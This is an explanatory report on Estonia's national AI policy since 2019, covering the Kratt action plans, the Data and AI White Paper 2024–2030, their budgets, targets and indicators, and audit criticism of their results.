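# Estonia's national AI policy since 2022: the Kratt action plans and the Data and AI White Paper 2024–2030

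## The second Kratt action plan, 2022–2023

Estonia has had a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2019. The policy consists mainly of action plans, which are short government documents that list tasks and give each an owner, a deadline and usually a budget. The first plan covered 2019–2021, the second 2022–2023, and the third runs from 2024 to 2026. Since 2024 the government has also had a Data and AI White Paper with goals for 2030. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications led the work until the end of 2024, when the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs took over.

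Estonians know the plans as *kratikava*, the "kratt plan". In the folklore that Maarika Merirand recounts in Eesti Elu's *Kratid*, a kratt is a creature made of household items or hay and brought to life through a bargain with the Devil. It does exactly what its master orders, but turns on him if it runs out of work. The government borrowed the word for narrow AI applications, meaning software that does a single task, as Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI* explained in 2019. Examples in the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) include software that the Agricultural Registers and Information Board uses to detect from satellite data whether a field has been mown, software that the Tax and Customs Board uses to find fraudulent VAT refunds, and the parliament's speech recogniser,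 HANS.

### The first plan and the Digital Agenda

An expert group under the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Government Office presented proposals in May 2019, and the cabinet adopted a strategy based on them on 25 July, according to the government's *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (2019). The budget was about €10 million, according to the third action plan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*. Siim Sikkut, the ministry official who chaired the group, wrote in the report of Estonia's AI taskforce that the country should first gather basic skills and test AI as widely as possible, then set specific long-term objectives. Most of the effort went into first projects in public bodies. By February 2020, these bodies had at least 27 AI solutions in use, against a goal of 50 for that year, according to government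 text that ComplexDiscovery republished.

The second plan also came under a broader strategy for the digital society as a whole, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Digiühiskonna arengukava* (2021), known in English as the Digital Agenda 2030. The first of the strategy's three areas is the use of digital solutions in the public sector, which no other national development plan covered. In a set of slides, Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer since 2018, summarised its long-term AI goal. Estonia was to be the first country in the world where people could handle their business with the state through a chatbot, and kratts were to make the state markedly more efficient. To get there, the government committed itself, among other things, to carrying out the kratt plan, which set out the work for the next two years, and to continually updating it.

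### Aims, owners and money

The second plan was late: according to e-Estonia's *Data as an Enabler*, Velsberg said in early 2022, when the plan's period had already begun, that he expected to submit it to the government within weeks. The AI task force that prepared it included officials from the ministries of economic affairs, justice and education, and the president of the IT industry's association. One motive for the plan was a slowly shrinking workforce, which gave both the state and companies a reason to automate. Velsberg said that the first plan had concentrated on public bodies and that the second would do more for companies, research, education, law and open data.

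*National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, lists the plan's aims. The government wanted more AI in the public sector to make e-services easier to use and the state more efficient. It wanted to show companies what AI could add to their business, and to support those already able to develop and test it. It also wanted data that people could find, reuse and trust, and a workforce with the skills to build AI solutions. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had lead responsibility, which it shared with the ministries of Justice and of Education and Research. A steering group under the Ministry of Economic Affairs was to monitor progress.

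The budget was at least €20 million, according to *Estonia’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023* by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory. This was twice the first plan's budget, for a shorter period. Digital Watch also reports a further €100 million for general digitisation, some of it for AI. It lists three grants for companies adopting AI: about €16.5 million for applied research, just under €20 million for joint research projects, and €56 million for automation. These total about €92 million, more than four times the plan's own budget, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. The Ministry of Economic Affairs later wrote that the general business grants of the period did not aim directly at raising AI use, although firms could spend them on it. The €20 million is therefore the better measure of what the state set aside specifically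 for AI.

### Three lines of work in the public sector

For public bodies the government set five main targets for the end of 2023, as Digital Watch lists them:

- 130 AI solutions in use, up from 80
- 60 institutions using AI, up from 40
- AI in ten widely used digital services
- 40 open-source AI components
- the launch of Bürokratt, the state's planned network of linked chatbots

The Ministry of Economic Affairs divided the work into three areas, which it called skills and capacity, central solutions, and support for carrying out projects.

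The plan's work on skills and capacity included dozens of training courses for officials and networks in which institutions could share experience. Through a service called the kratt support portfolio (*kratitoe portfell*), institutions could get help developing an idea, starting the project and preparing the tender, and could apply for flexible funding. The ministry reported strong demand, though most institutions asked fairly basic questions: what AI could do for them, what a successful project required, and who had done something similar.

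Central solutions were tools that the state would pay for once and everybody could use, so that agencies would not each have to pay for the same thing. One was Bürokratt. Another was the stock of reusable components (*kratijupid*, "bits of kratt"), which are open-source building blocks for AI applications that any public body or company may use and develop further free of charge. The National Audit Office gives as examples a tool from the Information System Authority (RIA, the state's IT agency) that strips names from documents, translation and speech software from the University of Tartu, and a text-analysis toolkit from the company Texta. The components are available in the state's code repository and on GitHub.

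A third central task, setting up shared computing infrastructure for AI in the government's own cloud, fell behind schedule. The aim was to spare institutions from each buying their own, and the first step was a roadmap due in September 2023. In the third plan, the ministry postponed the deadline by a year. When the National Audit Office finished its work in December 2024, the roadmap still did not exist and the responsible state IT centre was analysing the question.

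### Data as a precondition

The first plan had four strands of work: the public sector, the private sector, law, and education with research. The second added a fifth, "data as an enabler", according to slides by Velsberg (2023). The government added it because models learn from examples, and an institution with incomplete or undescribed records has little to train them on. Kristi Talving, a deputy secretary general at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and a member of the task force, told e-Estonia that a machine does not decide on its own and that "we have to give it lots of quality data". The need was greater because of the Estonian language, and Velsberg counted Estonian-language resources among the most valuable data for training algorithms.

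For data inside the state, the ministry carried out a data-management action plan, trained data stewards (the officials who look after an institution's data) and developed RIHAKE, a tool in which institutions describe the data they hold. According to the European Commission (2023), RIHAKE's purpose was simpler data management and compliance with national requirements. Under a separate action plan for open data, which the state releases to the public, the ministry improved the national open-data portal, helped institutions to publish, and worked on getting machine-readable data out of state registers. The target was 1,800 open datasets by the end of 2023, up from 709 when drafting began and 882 by early 2022. This was about two and a half times the starting figure, though Velsberg described it as a tripling.

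Data quality in state institutions improved less than the government had hoped. After the two-year plan ended, the National Audit Office surveyed 58 ministries, agencies and other state bodies, and 48 answered. Of these, 38 rated their own databases as satisfactory or poor, and a "satisfactory" rating still meant that data problems obstructed many AI projects. A third did nothing to assess or improve data quality. The auditors acknowledged the guidelines, the training and the newly appointed data managers, but saw no significant progress in the databases. They blamed a lack of resources and specialist knowledge.

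### Companies, research and law

In early 2022, Talving thought that start-ups had taken to AI quickly but that it was "a completely new concept" for firms in traditional industries. The targets for companies reflect this. Digital Watch reports that, by the end of 2023, support bodies were to assess the digital maturity of 180 businesses, carry out 150 feasibility assessments for AI and robotics, complete 27 pilot or demonstration projects, train 450 industrial employees and fund six to eight further AI pilots. AIRE, a new centre that helps manufacturers test AI before they invest, was responsible for much of this work, and an accelerator programme served start-ups. All of these targets measure the support given, so a support centre could meet them without any change in the share of firms using AI, which was 5.2% in 2023 among those with ten or more employees.

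The government mostly planned to maintain its support for research. It intended to keep AI research funding at €1.5 million a year and aimed for 80 doctorates a year across all of IT, not only AI. It also continued its long-standing support for Estonian language technology. Researchers and companies gained access to the LUMI supercomputer in Finland in 2022.

The main domestic task in the plan's legal strand was to amend the Administrative Procedure Act so that public bodies could take administrative decisions automatically. Officials were also to work on civil liability rules for AI and take part in negotiating the European Union's AI Act. The Baltic Course had reported that an earlier government was considering a separate "kratt law" because the provisions on AI were scattered across different statutes. Estonian officials took part in drafting both the EU rules and those of the Council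 of Europe. The domestic amendment was not ready in time, and the National Audit Office's 2025 overview still listed the bill as something for the ministry to send to the government that year. In slides from June 2023, Velsberg put the number of fully automated AI processes in the public sector at zero.

### The position at the end of 2023

Officials published running totals throughout these years, and on their face they show steady growth.

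| Date | AI projects or solutions | Organisations | Reusable components | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | – | Ministry of Economic Affairs |
| February 2020 | at least 27 | – | – | ComplexDiscovery |
| Early 2022 | 80 | 40 | – | e-Estonia |
| June 2023 | more than 120 | more than 40 | more than 40 | Velsberg |
| End of 2023 | about 130 | 60, or more than 65 | more than 60 | Ministry of Economic Affairs |

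By these figures, the government met its targets for solutions and institutions and comfortably beat its target for components. The number of institutions is uncertain, however. In the third plan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs put it at more than 65 in the introduction and at 60 a few pages later, then used 60 as the official baseline for the next period. The ministry's public list of AI solutions gives a count of 53 institutions.

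A bigger difficulty is that the target was for solutions in use, but the third plan describes the 130 as "projects carried out". The ministry then entered the same number in that plan as the starting level for "solutions implemented", although a project carried out can be a pilot that an institution tried and dropped. The National Audit Office found that the ministry's list of 130-odd entries included one-off efforts and solutions since retired, and that nobody had updated it for two or three years. Several specialists whom the auditors interviewed also doubted that some entries were AI, because the software could not learn. In the auditors' own survey, 20 of the 48 organisations had created AI solutions, and they had fewer than 30 in active use.

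The survey covered mainly ministries and national agencies, so its lower count does not mean that 100 of the 130 had gone out of use. No hospital responded, although health is the largest category on the ministry's list, with 27 entries. The true number in use at the end of 2023 was probably between the two figures, but the evidence does not allow a more exact estimate.

### Criticism and evaluation

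The sharpest criticism of the second plan came from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which opened the third plan's public-sector chapter with a review of strengths and weaknesses. It found that institutions worked project by project and did not always have money to keep finished solutions running. Staff did AI work on top of their ordinary duties, which the ministry described as innovation at the expense of night hours. Institutions duplicated each other's work because they did not know what others were doing, and they lost knowledge when people left. Officials also tended to build what was possible and easy, with little effect.

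The reusable components were also disappointing. Some institutions had used and extended them repeatedly, but they aged quickly and only a few were easy to reuse. Passing the target of 40 by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence that the state avoided much duplicated work.

Funding explains a good part of this. EU grants paid for most AI development, and the National Audit Office points out that institutions can usually spend such grants on building an application but not on maintaining it. Once the grant ends, the institution must pay for maintenance from its own budget or let the software become outdated. The targets probably contributed too, because a small tool that took a month to build counted as one solution, the same as a system that changed how an agency worked.

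The government has not published a formal evaluation of the 2022–2023 plan. The steering group was supposed to report on progress every year, and a full analysis of results was to follow once the plan ended. The OECD database entry *National AI Strategy 2.0*, last updated in August 2025, lists the plan as evaluated and the results as not public. The National Audit Office wrote in May 2025 that the Ministry of Economic Affairs had not yet prepared any reports on carrying out any of its AI strategies. Both statements could be true if the evaluation was an internal review that the auditors did not count as a report, or if it was completed after they had finished.

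## The White Paper of 2024 and its goals for 2030

By the end of 2023 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications had separate plans for kratts, open data, data management, language technology and privacy technology, most of them short. It drew on all of them for the Data and AI White Paper (*Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat 2024-2030*), which covers the seven years from 2024 to 2030. The title page lists the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Education and Research, and the Government Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The Ministry of Economic Affairs led the drafting, and the other ministries, universities, companies and the IT industry's association contributed and commented.

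On 19 February 2024 the ministry sent the draft and two action plans to other ministries, universities, business associations and non-profits such as the Estonian Human Rights Centre, in an e-mail headed *Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat ning tehisintellekti ja andmete tegevuskavad* (2024). The paper was still a draft on 7 March, when the Government Office replied with comments. The *2024 ODM factsheet Estonia* (2025), from the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, lists the paper among the policies that Estonia had introduced. The goals, figures and promises below come from the February draft.

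### Standing and oversight

The paper has no budget. The ministry meant it to link the Digital Agenda 2030 with two short action plans, one for AI (2024–2026) and one for data (2024–2025), which form its annexes. The deputy secretaries general in charge of each field were to approve the action plans and make sure that funding was available.

The Government Office (Riigikantselei) doubted that a white paper was enough for all of the draft's goals, although its own name was on the title page. In its *Tagasiside andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamatule ning seonduvatele tegevusplaanidele* (2024), State Secretary Taimar Peterkop called the draft a very good start. He wrote that a white paper suits ministries that want to agree on common positions, but that some of the goals needed a stronger agreement. Improving the indicators would also take money, which cannot be planned through a white paper.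 He added that setting indicators outside the official development plans would create a parallel chain of management for no clear reason.

He also found it confusing that the draft both elaborated the Digital Agenda and assumed it would be rewritten. The ministry did intend to rewrite it. The first task in the data annex, *Andmete tegevuskava 2024-2025* (2024), was to bring the Digital Agenda into line with the White Paper, although the Agenda was the senior document, by the second quarter of 2024.

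Two steering groups, one for data and one for AI, were to monitor the work. The ministry chaired both, and their members came from ministries, agencies with important data, and partners outside the state. Each group was to receive a progress overview twice a year and update its action plan annually. The ministry was to report once a year to the steering bodies of the Digital Agenda and of the research and enterprise strategy, and to the public at an open meeting. It also promised to post results against the indicators on its website. Within a year these duties passed to the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs.

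### The three strands

The ministry wanted Estonia to lead the world in its data economy and the quality of its public administration, and it divided the work into three strands.

The strand on data-based government and economy covers data management, open data, company reporting, research and teaching, and the use of data in policy decisions. Its aim was for Estonia to have the world's largest data economy as a share of GDP. The ministry estimated that Estonia already ranked first in Europe and second in the world, behind the United States. By 2030, good data were to support every state decision, and a virtual assistant was to search and analyse information for officials and suggest options.

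The AI strand is titled in Estonian *krativäeline riik ja ühiskond*, roughly "a kratt-powered state and society". The ministry kept the Digital Agenda's goal that the Bürokratt chatbot and other AI tools would cover all public services, on any common device, by 2030. Eight institutions were using Bürokratt when the ministry wrote the draft. Every ministry was to name a person responsible for AI by 2025. For the Estonian language, the ministry promised a 15-billion-word collection of text for training and testing language models, and a foundation model (a large general model on which others can build applications) suited to Estonian language and culture. It also wanted at least three AI research centres that would count as top-level in the EU.

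The strand on trustworthy, human-centred AI and data covered rights, security and public confidence. The ministry observed that people's trust in the digital state was high but not guaranteed. At the time, 77% of residents felt positive about using AI to automate more routine work.

The draft lists well over a hundred promised actions without ranking them. The Government Office asked the ministry to prioritise them by impact, since there would not be enough money for them all. It wanted the state to start by using existing AI tools for simple tasks such as taking minutes and gathering information. It also complained that many of the actions, such as appointing people, drawing up plans and submitting reports, would create new bureaucracy, even though the programme was meant to automate bureaucracy.

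### Indicators and how the ministry planned to measure them

Each strand has three indicators.

| Strand | Indicator | Baseline | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data economy, share of GDP | 10.5% | 15% |
| Data | Firms using big data | 10% | 75% |
| Data | Public bodies at data-maturity level 4 | 0% | 50% |
| AI | Efficiency gain in the public sector, in euros | Not yet assessed | "TBC" |
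| AI | Public bodies using AI | 3% | 75% |
| AI | Firms using AI | 5.2% | 75% |
| Trust | People with basic data literacy | None | 80% |
| Trust | People avoiding private services because of data or AI concerns | None | "TBC" |
| Trust | People avoiding public services because of data or AI concerns | None | "TBC" |

To measure the data economy, analysts estimate the value of data from costs. They work out roughly how much of their resources, such as staff time, firms spend on work with data, then add an allowance for intermediate consumption and profit. Statistics Estonia (Statistikaamet), which produces the national accounts, objected in February 2024 that any figure tying the data economy to GDP is highly conjectural and that the method is not mature enough for those accounts. A rise from 10.5% to 15% could reflect a change in assumptions as easily as a change in the economy.

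The ministry defined the big-data indicator as the share of firms that analyse data from any source, in-house or through a contractor. The European Commission's 2025 report on Estonia's digital progress puts that share at 25.6% in 2023, two and a half times the ministry's baseline of 10%. The baseline probably comes from an older, narrower question about big data alone. If so, the share of firms analysing data has to triple to meet the goal, and the sevenfold rise in the table is partly due to the change in definition.

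The ministry counts a firm or public body as using AI if it uses at least one AI technology. The company figure comes from Eurostat and excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. The 3% for public bodies looks low given that 60 organisations had carried out AI projects by 2023, probably because the ministry divides by a large total. Elsewhere in the draft, it counts 2,232 holders of public information at local level, and 60 is just under 3% of that number. With a total of that size, which presumably includes schools and kindergartens, the 75% goal would require nearly 1,700 bodies to use AI, most of them small.

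Level 4 on the data-maturity scale means "managed". Assessors were to examine how well an organisation manages and analyses its data, its skills and processes, and whether it meets the legal requirements. The ministry planned to develop the assessment framework in 2024–2025, so the baseline of zero was set before the framework existed.

The indicator for basic data literacy is the share of people aged 16–74 with at least basic skills in all five areas: communication, analysis, problem-solving, data management and safety. It is based on what people report having done in the previous three months. The ministry modelled its 80% target on the EU's identical target for basic digital skills, but had no Estonian baseline for data literacy.

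The remaining three indicators were unfinished in February 2024. Of the nine indicators, only the efficiency gain would show whether AI saves the state any money. The ministry wanted to measure this gain by putting a value in euros on lighter workloads, automated processes and better decisions, but first had to assess the starting point. For the two trust indicators, it planned to ask people in a general opinion survey whether they avoided services because of distrust, the use of AI or the handling of their data. It still had to design the method, find a baseline and choose a target. Statistics Estonia asked the ministry to work out the methods with the bodies concerned, or at least to get their agreement.

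### The EU's 75% and Estonia's 75%

The ministry described its goal for AI in companies as part of the EU's Digital Decade targets for 2030, but Estonia's target is considerably harder to meet. The EU-wide target is for 75% of firms to use at least one of cloud computing, AI and data analytics, so a firm that uses cloud accounting but no AI counts towards it. Estonia wants 75% of firms to use AI specifically, and the European Commission's report shows a separate Estonian target of 75% for each of the three technologies.

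In 2023, 52.6% of Estonian firms used cloud services, so more than half already met the EU's test and the country was at most 22 percentage points short of the target. Counting AI alone, it was 70 points short.

### The condition of the state's data

The ministry concluded that Estonia had built services first and had not managed its public data as an asset. Only 8% of state agencies had adopted the standard for describing data, and 28% had mapped all their data. Fewer than half had named somebody responsible for data. Most fixed errors as they were discovered but did nothing systematic to prevent them, so in practice they first fixed the errors that drew the strongest complaints.

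State rules already provided for master data, the authoritative records that one register keeps and all others should reuse. But agencies had labelled nearly 70,000 data objects as master data, which the ministry took as proof that the rule was not working. The ministry also estimated that the country needed about 12,200 more people with data skills, including about 400 in central government.

Open data had fared better. Its volume had grown more than 44-fold in five years, and Estonia had climbed from second-to-last to third place in the EU's open-data ranking. In 2024 data.europa.eu reported that Estonia had a network of over 600 public-sector data experts and more than 1,800 datasets on its national portal, the number the government had aimed to reach by the end of 2023. However, a few institutions had published most of the datasets. Of the 110 institutions that had published anything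 by the end of 2023, 54 had published only one dataset.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Statistics Estonia pointed out that the ministry often gave no source for its survey results, so readers could not judge the method. The figures are also not entirely consistent. In one chapter, 28% of agencies had mapped all their data, while in another, 58% lacked a full overview of their data, which would leave 42% with one. The general picture is more reliable because it is consistent with the National Audit Office's later survey of state bodies, which found many databases unsatisfactory.

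### Asking for data once

The main remedy is an old principle of Estonian digital government called "once-only", which holds that the state should ask for a piece of information once and then reuse it. The ministry wanted agencies to check the quality of data when they first enter a register, so that nobody has to clean them later. Agencies would agree on conditions that data must meet before the state can reuse them automatically, and on a timetable that starts with the most valuable datasets. A new official, the state data architect, would be in charge of the value and management of data across the public sector and lead the once-only work.

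By the ministry's count, 32 state agencies require more than 400 reports from businesses, containing over 60,000 data fields in total. In a project called Reporting 3.0 (*Aruandlus 3.0*), Statistics Estonia, the Tax and Customs Board and the central bank reviewed all the data they asked employers for about their workforce and cut it from more than 400 fields to 32.

The remaining fields should also take less work to fill in. A company records the details needed for reports once, in its accounting software, together with the relevant transaction. When a report is due, the software compiles the details and sends them to the right agency over X-tee, the state's secure data-exchange network. For this to work, agencies must define each field in the same way and be able to receive machine-readable data, and software makers must support X-tee. Existing descriptions of state registers were too general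 to show which fields an agency could reuse. Twenty of the 32 agencies had joined the group working through these steps.

The ministry wanted to use similar methods to cut companies' reporting burden by at least 70% from its 2023 level by 2030, and set the same goal for citizens. The workforce example makes a large cut plausible, but it involved three agencies with overlapping questions, which made it a favourable case, and a report with a tenth of the fields may take more than a tenth of the time. A 2020 study estimated possible savings of 14 million working hours and €200 million a year, but for the whole of what Estonians call the real-time economy, which includes electronic invoices and receipts as well as reports. Statistics Estonia also asked what data the 2023 starting point rested on, since the ministry had written that many agencies did not measure the burden, and without a starting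 figure nobody can establish whether it has fallen by 70%.

Statistics Estonia was also worried about money, because it already coordinated data management for the whole state without permanent funding for the job. The ministry now wanted every public body to have a data and AI strategy and every ministry's area to have a support unit, although few institutions had managed to hire the people they needed. The agency proposed strengthening the existing centres of expertise before creating new ones. It stood to gain from that advice, but the ministry's own figures on staff shortages support the proposal.

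### Sharing data and keeping track of it

The ministry also wanted organisations to exchange more data. It planned a national data marketplace where companies could exchange data with one another and with the state, and where individuals could also take part. People and firms would be able to sell data that the state holds, presumably data about themselves. The draft contains a promise to develop the concept and carry it out, but no prices or rules for such sales. In a separate statement of its EU policy, the Government Office argued that the technology for a data marketplace should be EU-wide and that the European Commission should lead its development.

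The ministry promised to invest in privacy-enhancing technologies to make wider data sharing safer. These technologies let an organisation get a result from data while seeing as little of the data as possible, for example by computing on encrypted records. They reduce the amount of personal information in circulation and the damage a leak can do. The ministry also promised to make them easier to use when the state shares data with companies or companies share data with each other.

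The Information System Authority develops two existing services that give people some control over their data. Through the consent service, a person can allow the state to pass specified personal data to a named provider for a stated purpose. A provider needs this consent when it has no other legal ground for using the data. If the person agrees, the data travel over X-tee. With the data tracker, people can look up on the state portal, eesti.ee, which public bodies have used their data. The ministry believed that Estonia was the only country with the groundwork for either service across the whole state.

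Companies and the public had adopted the consent service more readily than the state had. By 2023, 21 private-sector information systems were using it and people had given more than 350,000 consents. Among public bodies, 89% neither used it nor planned to, and 70% neither used nor planned to use the data tracker. Only 13 central-government systems had connected to the tracker, and no local government had. A person who finds nothing in the tracker therefore cannot tell whether no one has looked at their data or an unconnected agency has. Most public bodies (75%) kept logs of their operations, so missing records were not the main obstacle.

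The ministry promised to give both services a firmer legal basis and more functions, and to help agencies that wanted to connect. It also planned a "digital twin", a single gateway where people could find the tracker, their consents and their permissions, and change or end the digital services the state provides them. Another aim was to let people choose which services the state may offer them automatically based on their data. The draft has no target for the number of agencies connected to either service, although the low take-up suggests that this was where a target was most needed.

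### Safeguards for AI

As the state automates more decisions, people may find it harder to see how officials reach them, and the ministry listed this among the main threats. It promised three tools in response:

- **An algorithm transparency standard.** Public bodies would publish what each algorithm in an important service or decision is for and how it works.
- **An impact-assessment model.** This would come with guidance and help an institution to work through the possible harms of a system.
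- **A testing sandbox.** Public bodies and companies could have experts examine a system's accuracy, quality and risks and advise on compliance with the EU's AI Act. They could also try the system on people in a controlled setting before release.

To support these, the White Paper proposed a framework for supervising algorithms, with regulators who have the technical skill to inspect them, and general rules for automated administrative decisions, which the previous plan had failed to deliver. Estonia was also to run a project with Lithuania in 2024–2026 to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination in public-sector systems.

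The ministry wanted these safeguards to remain light. It listed unreasonable EU obligations as a threat alongside data leaks and discrimination, and wrote that the law should target problem cases and not become a barrier to developing AI. The draft leaves open whether the transparency standard would be binding, because the ministry wrote only of developing and offering it. None of the nine indicators covers the safeguards, so the ministry could reach every goal in the table even if no public body published an algorithm or completed an impact assessment.

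## The 2024–2026 action plan: money, tasks and responsible bodies

The third AI action plan turns the White Paper's aims into tasks, each with a responsible body and usually a deadline. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications led the drafting. It interviewed 220 people from universities, companies and public bodies, and surveyed 2,150 residents about their attitudes to AI and machine translation. The plan is also Estonia's national AI strategy under the EU's coordinated plan on AI.

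### What the €85 million covers

The ministry wrote that Estonia would put at least €85 million into the plan over three years, or about €28 million a year, up from €10 million a year under the previous plan. The sum includes only money already in the state budget, so it does not show how much the tasks needed. Part of it is EU money that passes through the budget; the ministry marked several tasks as funded by the EU's recovery fund or the European Social Fund.

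These are the largest budgets for work due by the end of 2026:

| Task | Budget | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible funding for public-sector AI projects | €12 million | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Early 2025 |
| AI competence centre | €9.8 million | Ministry of Economic Affairs | 2025–2026 |
| AI plans in at least 70 public bodies | €9.7 million | Ministry of Economic Affairs and the bodies | End of 2026 |
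| Research centre for trustworthy AI | €7.5 million | Ministries of Education, Economic Affairs and Justice | Mid-2025 |
| Bürokratt | €5.8 million | Information System Authority | End of 2026 |
| Training 1,100 IT specialists | €5.25 million | Ministry of Education and its agency Harno | End of 2026 |
| Language technology research | About €1.6 million a year | Institute of the Estonian Language and two ministries | Continuous |
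| Concept and roadmap for giving people control of their data | €4.2 million | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Early 2024 |

The ministry did not show how it arrived at the total. The budgets of the individual tasks, with annual amounts counted once for each of the three years, add up to about €94 million. Two of these budgets, €6 million for vocational IT education and about €3 million for language learning, belong to social-fund programmes that continue after 2026. Without them, the sum is almost exactly €85 million, so the ministry probably left them out.

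If so, the total is a poor measure of spending on AI. It includes €3.9 million for the data network that links universities and schools, and the IT specialists in the table may train in software development or security. But it leaves out the main support programmes for companies, which have no budget in the plan.

The National Audit Office gives a lower figure for the same plan, about €60 million, and does not explain the difference. It counts only the €12 million of project funding as money for creating AI solutions and treats the rest as supporting work. For comparison, the state planned to spend €243 million on developing digital government over the same three years.

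### Targets for public bodies

The ministry wanted public bodies to have put 300 AI solutions into use by the end of 2026, up from 130, and 85 institutions to be using AI, up from 60. The target for solutions is much more ambitious than the target for institutions. If both were met, the average institution using AI would go from about two solutions to three or four, while only 25 more institutions would be using AI.

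This does not fit well with the White Paper's goal that 75% of public bodies use AI by 2030. If that goal means nearly 1,700 institutions, as the ministry's baseline suggests, 85 would be about 4% of all public bodies. To reach the goal, the state would have to add around 400 institutions a year from 2027, compared with the 25 it planned to add over the previous three years. The total number of public bodies is an inference, but no plausible figure would close the gap.

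The target of 85 institutions using AI also conflicts with another target in the same plan. The ministry wanted 100 institutions to adopt Bürokratt by the end of 2026, up from eight, and 180 services to be connected to it, up from six. Since Bürokratt is itself an AI application, at least 100 institutions would then be using AI. The ministry apparently set the two targets separately.

The €12 million of project funding was the main tool for reaching 300 solutions. If that money alone paid for the 170 additional solutions, each would get about €70,000. This would be enough for many small tools but not for large systems, and the ministry had complained that institutions built easy solutions with little effect. The ministry set no target for savings or for the number of solutions still running after a few years.

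In the National Audit Office's survey, 37 of 48 organisations had no strategy or action plan for AI. The 2024–2026 plan sets aside €9.7 million to address this. Under the ministry's task, at least 70 bodies were to write and carry out an AI plan, with an average of nearly €140,000 each. Every ministry was also to appoint a person responsible for AI by the end of 2025, and the 2024–2026 plan sets aside almost €1.6 million for this.

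Smaller sums paid for advice and training. The ministry planned to help at least 30 institutions a year with brainstorming, tender preparation and workshops in which experts identify possible uses of AI. It also planned to train at least 500 public-sector managers and employees a year. Both measures addressed obstacles that the auditors later found. Of the 20 organisations that had built AI solutions, 60% named a lack of technical knowledge and 65% named project funding or costs.

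### Safeguards and control over data

The ministry set numerical targets for some of the White Paper's safeguards. Public bodies were to apply the algorithm transparency standard to 60 algorithms, up from none, and the number of projects supported by the sandbox was to rise from four to 25. The standard was due by mid-2024 and the new sandbox service in the first half of 2025, but neither had a budget. The ministry also planned a legal analysis of whether the standard should be compulsory.

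The ministry also set targets, missing from the White Paper draft, for the consent service and the data tracker. It wanted 30 information systems connected to each by the end of 2024, provided that changes in the law allowed it. For the tracker, this meant roughly doubling the number from 14, with a budget of about €2.8 million. All important systems were to be connected to the tracker by the end of 2027. For the consent service, the ministry's starting figure was 21 public-sector systems. The White Paper draft gives the same number for private-sector systems, so one of the two labels is presumably wrong.

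The plan gave less attention to officials' own use of commercial chatbots. The ministry promised advice and guidelines on using language models lawfully, again without a budget. The National Audit Office found that 41 of the 48 organisations used foreign AI tools and that 33 had no internal rules for them.

### Companies: AIRE and Tehnopol

The interim goal was for 26% of companies to use AI by the end of 2026, up from 5.2% in 2023. Reaching the 2030 target would then require a further rise of 49 percentage points in four years. Two programmes were to provide most of the dedicated support for companies.

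AIRE opened in the second half of 2022, after a one-year pilot, as Estonia's member of an EU-wide network of digital innovation centres. It works mainly with manufacturers, using a method called "test before invest". AIRE can first assess how digitalised a company is, then whether AI or a robot would suit a particular business need. If the idea looks promising but is large or risky, the company can run a demonstration project with researchers from AIRE's partner universities. The project shows whether the technology works in that company before it pays for full deployment. AIRE then helps the company look for further funding, and some of the resulting solutions become publicly available.

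Tehnopol, a science park in Tallinn, runs the other programme, which gives companies grants of €15,000 to €50,000 for AI pilot projects. Each company must pay part of the cost. The support is divided between manufacturers and service companies in the priority fields of the state's research and enterprise strategy. Tehnopol also runs an accelerator, a short programme that helps start-up teams develop an AI product and find investors.

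The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications set these main targets for the end of 2026:

| Programme | Activity | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AIRE | Assessments of digital maturity | 200 |
| AIRE | Feasibility assessments for AI | 145 |
| AIRE | Feasibility assessments for robotics | 35 |
| AIRE | Demonstration projects | 38 |
| AIRE | Company employees trained in AI | 220 |
| AIRE | Companies advised on further funding | 66 |
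| Tehnopol | AI pilot projects supported | 15 |
| Tehnopol | Teams completing the accelerator | 20 |
| Both | AI companies that have raised private capital | 20 |

The plan gives no starting levels for these activities, so it is unclear whether the targets include work done before 2024. The targets are also small: even if every feasibility assessment, demonstration, pilot and accelerator place went to a different company, the two programmes would directly help only about 250. Estonia has several thousand firms with ten or more employees, so this help alone could not bring the share using AI anywhere near 26%. The ministry was therefore relying on other firms to copy successful examples or buy AI themselves. It noted that 53% of firms with AI used it as part of purchased business software.

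Another reason to doubt the target for private capital is that the ministry expected 20–30% of accelerator participants, or four to six of the 20 teams, to attract investment within a year. The rest needed to meet the target would have to come from AIRE's clients or earlier groups.

The ministry recognised that focusing its support on manufacturing meant starting with difficult cases, since the sector lags in productivity and in its use of data despite its large effect on the economy. It also recognised that there was not yet an established way to spread the results of AIRE's demonstrations to other firms. Of the tasks concerning companies, only one had its own budget, a €160,000 study of how tax breaks and grants might encourage investment in AI.

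Little is known about the effect of the support. In a 2026 OECD paper, Russo, Mollins and Rispal report early signs that manufacturers working with AIRE had become more digitally mature, but say a systematic evaluation is still needed. Companies that seek out such a centre may be keener on technology and might have improved anyway, so an evaluation would need to compare them with similar firms that received no help. By 2025, 23.4% of firms used AI, and Russo and colleagues think ready-made generative tools probably played an important part in lowering the barriers.

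In January 2026, AIRE began offering companies help with the EU's AI Act. It plans to focus further on manufacturing while also reaching out to sectors such as logistics, transport and energy.

### Research, training and computing power

The ministry kept the White Paper's goal of three top-level AI research centres but set no criteria for "top-level". When the ministry wrote the plan, Estonia was applying for EU research money to set up one or more centres. The €7.5 million in the budget was for a centre to develop skills and tools for trustworthy AI in companies and the public sector.

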